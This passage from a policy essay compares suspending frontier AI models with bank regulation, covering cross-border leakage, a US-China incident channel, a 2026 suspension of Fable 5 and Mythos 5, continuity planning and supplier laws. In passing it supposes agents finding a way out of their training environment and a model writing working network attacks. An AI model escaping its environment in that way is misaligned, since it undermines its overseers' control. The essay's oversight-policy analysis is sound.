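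A rule for all domestic developers removes much of the third premise. Aiyar and colleagues tested whether regulated banks responded to changes in each other's requirements and found no significant effect. They suggest that the foreign branches, which had a lower minimum, were better placed to take the business. The result comes from preliminary tests that they did not publish in full, but it suggests that business moves mainly to whoever faces the weaker rule.

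But halting every American developer because one failed would be excessive. The regulator could instead let the others continue until they reach the restricted company's level, then require them to pass the same tests. In the example, the rival would lose nothing for four months and would know in advance what it had to prove. This also addresses the fourth premise, because a careless rival couldn't take the lead without fixing its own problems.

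The rule would still not cover foreign developers. A six-month halt for all American companies would put the nearest foreign developer a month ahead if it is now five months behind, but would leave the Americans a two-month lead if it is eight months behind. Fist and colleagues want any intervention to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious laboratories and countries. They also want the United States to extend its lead over China to gain more time for managing risks.

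### Agreements between governments

Bank regulators deal with leakage across borders through reciprocity. Under Basel III, when one country raises its capital buffer against a credit boom, other countries' regulators apply the same buffer to their own banks' lending there. This requires a shared measure of capital and supervisors who trust each other's inspections, and the United States and China have no equivalent measure or trust for AI.

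The United States and China announced a new dialogue in late September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts. The White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. The texts agree on talks about risks and benefits and on a channel for communicating about incidents, but neither limits what any developer may do.

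In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. He said the two countries were setting up the channel and expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release.

Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expect the two countries to notify each other of incidents, not to agree on comprehensive governance. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He believes China is close enough behind the United States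 to think it can catch up.

The channel could still reduce leakage a little. If an American regulator halted a developer because its agents had found a new way out of their training environment, a warning might lead Chinese officials to check their own laboratories for the same weakness. But reciprocity would require each country to restrict its developers when the other did, and to verify that the other had complied. Fist and colleagues point out that in nuclear arms control, countries often would not sign an agreement until they could verify compliance.

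### Did the June suspension help Chinese developers?

After the government lifted its order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, NDTV Profit (2026) reported that critics thought the shutdown had given Chinese open-source developers valuable time. The article doesn't name the critics or give any figures.

The timing doesn't support the idea that the suspension produced better Chinese models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) compared models on June 17, five days after the order. The open model, GLM-5.2, scored 51 on an index of benchmarks, matching an OpenAI model from 3.4 months earlier, while Fable 5 scored 60. GLM-5.2's developer must have finished nearly all the work on it before the suspension.

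Two large Chinese models came out soon after Anthropic restored access on July 1. Tunguz, an investor who writes about AI, dates Kimi K3 to July 16 and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 to July 19. Each has more than 2 trillion parameters. Training a model that large usually takes weeks or months, so both were probably well under way by June 12. The suspension lasted only 18 days, about a seventh of a four-month lead, and Anthropic did not have to stop training.

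The claim is more plausible for customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) called the two months to late August a breakout period for open models and said that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. Some businesses may have tried those models because Fable 5 had just disappeared, or because the models had become good enough. Weekly usage data on Fable 5's former customers would help separate the two explanations, especially if it showed how many switched in June, whether they chose Chinese or American models, and how many returned in July.

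## Keeping dependent services running when a model is suspended

Someone who used a suspended model to write emails can switch to another developer's model within a day. A hospital or payments firm that has built a model into its daily work needs longer, because it has to check that another model can do the same job. Bank regulators face a similar problem when a bank fails, because its customers still need access to their money to pay rent.

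### How bank customers keep access to their money

The FDIC usually closes a failing bank on a Friday evening, after inviting other banks to bid in confidence. The winning bank takes over the deposits, and the branches reopen under its name on Monday. Customers can normally keep using checks and debit cards over the weekend.

If no buyer is ready for a failed bank, the FDIC can set up a bridge bank, a temporary bank that takes over the deposits and keeps the business going until someone buys it. A bridge bank can operate for two years, which the FDIC can extend to five. Regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank so suddenly on Friday, March 10, 2023, that they had no buyer. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit, and companies with payrolls to meet didn't know whether they would get that money back. On Sunday officials promised to protect all deposits, and on Monday customers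 could use them through a bridge bank.

A receiver can also enforce a failed bank's contracts, even those written to end when the bank fails. The company that runs the bank's computers therefore has to keep running them.

The largest banks must write resolution plans, or living wills, and regulators can penalize a bank for a bad plan. In December 2016, regulators decided that Wells Fargo had not fixed the faults in its plan and barred it from setting up foreign banks or buying nonbank companies until it did.

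Much of this works because deposits are harmless and any sound bank can hold them. A model may itself be dangerous, in which case moving it to a new operator would not remove the danger. A bridge operator makes sense when the problem is the developer, for instance because it has gone bankrupt or its executives defy orders. If the model is dangerous, customers need a different one, and the useful parts of bank practice are identifying who depends on the service, arranging a substitute confidentially and rehearsing the switch.

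### The June 2026 suspension

Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 got almost no notice on June 12. At 9:26 p.m. Eastern time, Amazon Web Services, which sells access to Claude, announced that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Commerce Secretary Lutnick's letter had arrived about four hours earlier. GitHub (2026) also suspended Fable 5 that day in Copilot, its coding assistant, and apologized. AI Central's *Grounded* reports that by 9:59 p.m., programs that called either model received an error pointing to the older Opus 4.8.

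Ordinary withdrawals are much slower. AWS's *Claude Fable 5* lists June 9, 2027 as the model's earliest retirement date and a wind-down period of at least six months. GitHub (2026) announced on July 31 that it would drop six models from Copilot, giving a month's notice and suggesting a replacement for each.

In June a replacement was easy to find because all the other Claude models stayed available, but a program written to call only Fable 5 would have stopped working until someone changed it. During a smaller failure on July 16, Copilot users could avoid the problem by choosing another model or a setting called Auto. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that a fault at the model's provider caused errors for four and a half hours, with almost 31 percent of requests failing at the worst point.

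The documented losses were small. TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks* notes that the immediate impact was limited because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Some subscribers had upgraded to try it, and VTC News' *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic*, drawing on Reddit posts, reports that Anthropic offered partial refunds to people who had bought or upgraded a plan between June 9 and June 14. Some Americans said they had received nothing. Europeans did better by using their legal right to cancel an online purchase within 14 days.

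Security specialists complained the most. *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026) reports that about 100 of them had signed the open letter against the order by June 15. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders." But they also wrote that many of them used comparable models for security audits every day, according to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*. If that is right, losing Fable 5 did defenders little harm.

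Organizations using the Mythos models probably had more to lose. In May, Reuters' *Anthropic's Mythos sends US banks rushing to plug cyber holes* (2026) described large banks using the preview version to find hundreds or thousands of minor flaws, and repairing in days what might once have waited weeks. That backlog may have given their staff enough repairs to fill two weeks without the model. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* says some American partners kept access to the preview, which would have reduced the disruption, but this is unconfirmed. DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some government users lost access too, though the cause may have been the separate supply-chain dispute.

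Defenders had to wait two weeks for an exception that let them use Mythos 5 again. The exception covered government agencies and private companies (Berker, 2026, *US allows limited re-release of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*). When Fable 5 came back on July 1, Anthropic said cloud platforms would follow as quickly as possible, and Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) found it working on AWS the same day.

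Much of the press coverage was about what could have happened. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* quotes Chandrakant Agrawal, an Indian software executive, warning that entire business processes can fail when a model disappears. In Business Standard's *Fable 5 shutdown exposes geopolitics of AI access, risks of dependence*, another executive says the government revoked the technology "inside ninety minutes." Officials reportedly set that deadline, but the models stayed up for hours after it passed. Both executives describe a general risk, not a loss at their own companies.

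In February 2024 a cyberattack shut down Change Healthcare, which processed medical claims for much of the United States. The American Hospital Association surveyed nearly 1,000 hospitals, and 74 percent reported a direct effect on patient care. Suspending a model that hospitals had used for a year could be as disruptive.

### Why replacing a model is hard

A customer's software often depends on small details of how the model it was built around behaves. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave two versions of GPT-4 the same programming problems. The share of answers that ran without changes fell from 52 percent for the March version to 10 percent for the June version, mainly because the newer version had started putting formatting marks around its code. A program that ran the answers directly would have broken, even though the code itself was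 not necessarily worse.

Small differences matter more for agents, because their errors accumulate. An agent that gets 99 percent of steps right finishes a 20-step task without an error about 82 percent of the time. With a replacement model that gets 97 percent right, the figure falls to about 54 percent. The customer may not notice until it runs its own tests, and it may have written those tests around the old model's typical mistakes.

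Replacing a model takes even longer in regulated uses. American bank supervisors have long expected banks to validate a model before relying on it and again after important changes. A company that builds a language model into a medical device may need the FDA's approval to replace the model. The FDA can approve some planned changes in advance, and manufacturers could ask it to approve a substitute model this way, though a complete replacement may be too large a change to qualify.

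Customers may also depend on the same model through several services without knowing it. In June, Fable 5 became unavailable on Anthropic's own service, AWS and Copilot within hours, so a company that bought it from Anthropic and kept AWS as a backup lost access through both.

### Five tools

| Tool | When it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Notice period | The danger is slow or uncertain | Attackers use the time |
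| Maintained earlier model | The fault is specific to the new model | The earlier model has the same fault |
| Exemption for essential users | The regulator can name them in advance | Someone steals their access |
| Second supplier | One developer's models all go offline | The supplier lacks spare chips, or resells the same model |
| Temporary operator | The developer fails but the model is safe | The model is the danger |

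A regulator could have the dangerous function switched off immediately but give several days' notice before suspending the rest of the model.

A maintained earlier model is probably the most useful of the five, because the developer already has the chips to run it, while rivals might not have the capacity to serve everyone at once. In the earlier example, the order could require the developer to serve its previous model on the 200,000 chips that had run the banned one, which would also keep those chips from being used for research. But the regulator has to test the earlier model for the same danger. In June the error messages sent users to Opus 4.8, which, by Anthropic's account, could do everything described in the Amazon report.

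The regulator can grant exemptions much faster if it already has a list of hospitals, utilities and network defenders. Each exempt user should get only the functions it needs, through registered accounts, so that a thief who steals a hospital's password can't use the model to write attack software.

In IT Brew's *Should companies plan to switch AI models?*, Victor Wieczorek of the security company GuidePoint suggests a mix of frontier, older and open-weight models for customers who want a second supplier. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can keep using it if the developer shuts down, although it may be several months behind the best models.

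The natural candidate for temporary operator is a cloud company that already hosts the model. It could serve existing customers under the regulator's supervision, avoiding the risks of the government running the model itself. It could not repair or improve the model without the developer's staff, so the arrangement should last months rather than the years a bridge bank may operate.

### Two laws on financial firms' suppliers

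The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and payments firms to plan for losing a technology supplier. They must keep a register of their technology contracts, assess whether they rely too much on one company, and test their exit plans for services that support important functions. Contracts for those services must include notice periods and a transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service. A European payments firm that uses a model to support an important function almost certainly has to plan for losing it.

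DORA also lets European supervisors designate suppliers as critical, inspect them and recommend changes. The supervisors can fine a supplier for withholding information, but not for rejecting a recommendation. If a supplier does reject one, national authorities can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using the service, after giving them time to switch. The first list of critical suppliers, published in November 2025, had 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. It did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, so supervisors could oversee them only indirectly, through the cloud providers that resell their models and the financial firms that use those models.

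Britain's regime for critical third parties also began in January 2025, and it puts duties on the suppliers themselves. A company designated by the Treasury must report serious incidents, rehearse its response to them and plan how it would end a service in an orderly way. Financial regulators can stop a company that breaks the rules from serving the firms they supervise. By January 2026 the Treasury had not designated any companies, and a House of Commons committee urged it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year.

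Neither law covers hospitals. They also would not have kept Fable 5 available in June, because a contract can't make an American company disobey an American order. But a firm with a tested exit plan would have had another model ready.

### A suspension hour by hour

Suppose testers find that a widely used model will write working attacks on computer networks, and the developer cannot quickly block this. The regulator suspends the model at 2 p.m. on a Tuesday.

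One customer is a payments firm whose fixed rules flag 1,000 suspicious payments an hour. The model clears 90 percent of them and sends the other 100 to staff, who can check 150 an hour. The previous model clears 85 percent, which would leave staff with 150, the most they can check. With no model, staff would fall behind by 850 payments an hour, and 3,400 would be waiting by 6 p.m.

The other customer is a hospital that uses the model to draft doctors' notes and to sort 500 patient messages a day by urgency. The hospital has tested the previous model on notes but not on messages.

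| Time | Regulator and developer | Payments firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | List essential users; keep the previous model running | Tests the previous model every month | Registers as an essential user |
| Tuesday, 2 p.m. | Switch off coding functions for everyone and the whole model for ordinary customers | Switches to the previous model within minutes | Keeps text-only access for 72 hours |
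| 3 p.m. | Watch exempt accounts for unusual requests | Staff work at full capacity | Moves notes to the previous model; doctors check each draft |
| 6 p.m. | Contact essential users who have not switched | Finds that its customer chat, from another supplier, used the suspended model; sends customers to the phone line | Runs both models on every message |
| Wednesday, 2 p.m. | Publish the evidence and the conditions for return | Rechecks a sample of the payments that the previous model cleared | Nurses compare the two models' answers |
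| Friday, 2 p.m. | End the exemption | Continues on the previous model | Switches messages to the previous model, with nurses reading all of them |

By Friday the hospital has compared the models on nearly 1,500 messages. If the previous model has not missed an urgent one, it probably misses fewer than about one message in 500, by the rule of thumb for trials with no failures. At 500 messages a day, that could still mean one missed emergency every day, so the nurses have to keep reading the messages.

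The exemption is safe only because the danger lies in the code the model writes. If its text were dangerous enough, the hospital would have to lose access on Tuesday with everyone else, and nurses would have to sort the messages that afternoon. The hospital should practice this at least once a year.

### Too important to restrict

The more essential services depend on a model, the more harm a suspension does and the less willing officials will be to order one. This gives developers a reason to sign up hospitals quickly. Bank regulators have shown a similar reluctance. After the government rescued Continental Illinois in 1984, the Comptroller of the Currency acknowledged to Congress that regulators would not let the country's largest banks fail.

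Advance planning partly addresses this argument. Officials in the example could act on Tuesday afternoon because they knew payments would keep moving. Suspending a model is also milder than closing a bank, since customers get somewhat worse service for a while and the regulator can restore the old service.

Officials might not use a plan they have prepared, because under pressure they usually prefer whatever seems least risky at the time. Swiss authorities had a resolution plan for Credit Suisse, but when the bank was collapsing in March 2023, they arranged a takeover by its rival UBS instead.

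Dealing with dependence before a crisis would help, as regulators did when they restricted Wells Fargo over its resolution plan. An AI regulator could require each developer to hold a yearly drill in which its essential customers switch to their substitutes for a day. If too many failed, the developer could not sign up new essential customers until the ones that failed had passed. This would put little burden on existing users and keep dependence from growing faster than customers' ability to switch.

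This doesn't help when no other model can do the job. A drill would show that the hospital or utility had no substitute, and the customer would then need either a standing exemption or a way to work without AI. The regulator should choose between these before the customer depends on the model, because an exemption agreed in advance can include security conditions that there would be no time to negotiate in an emergency.
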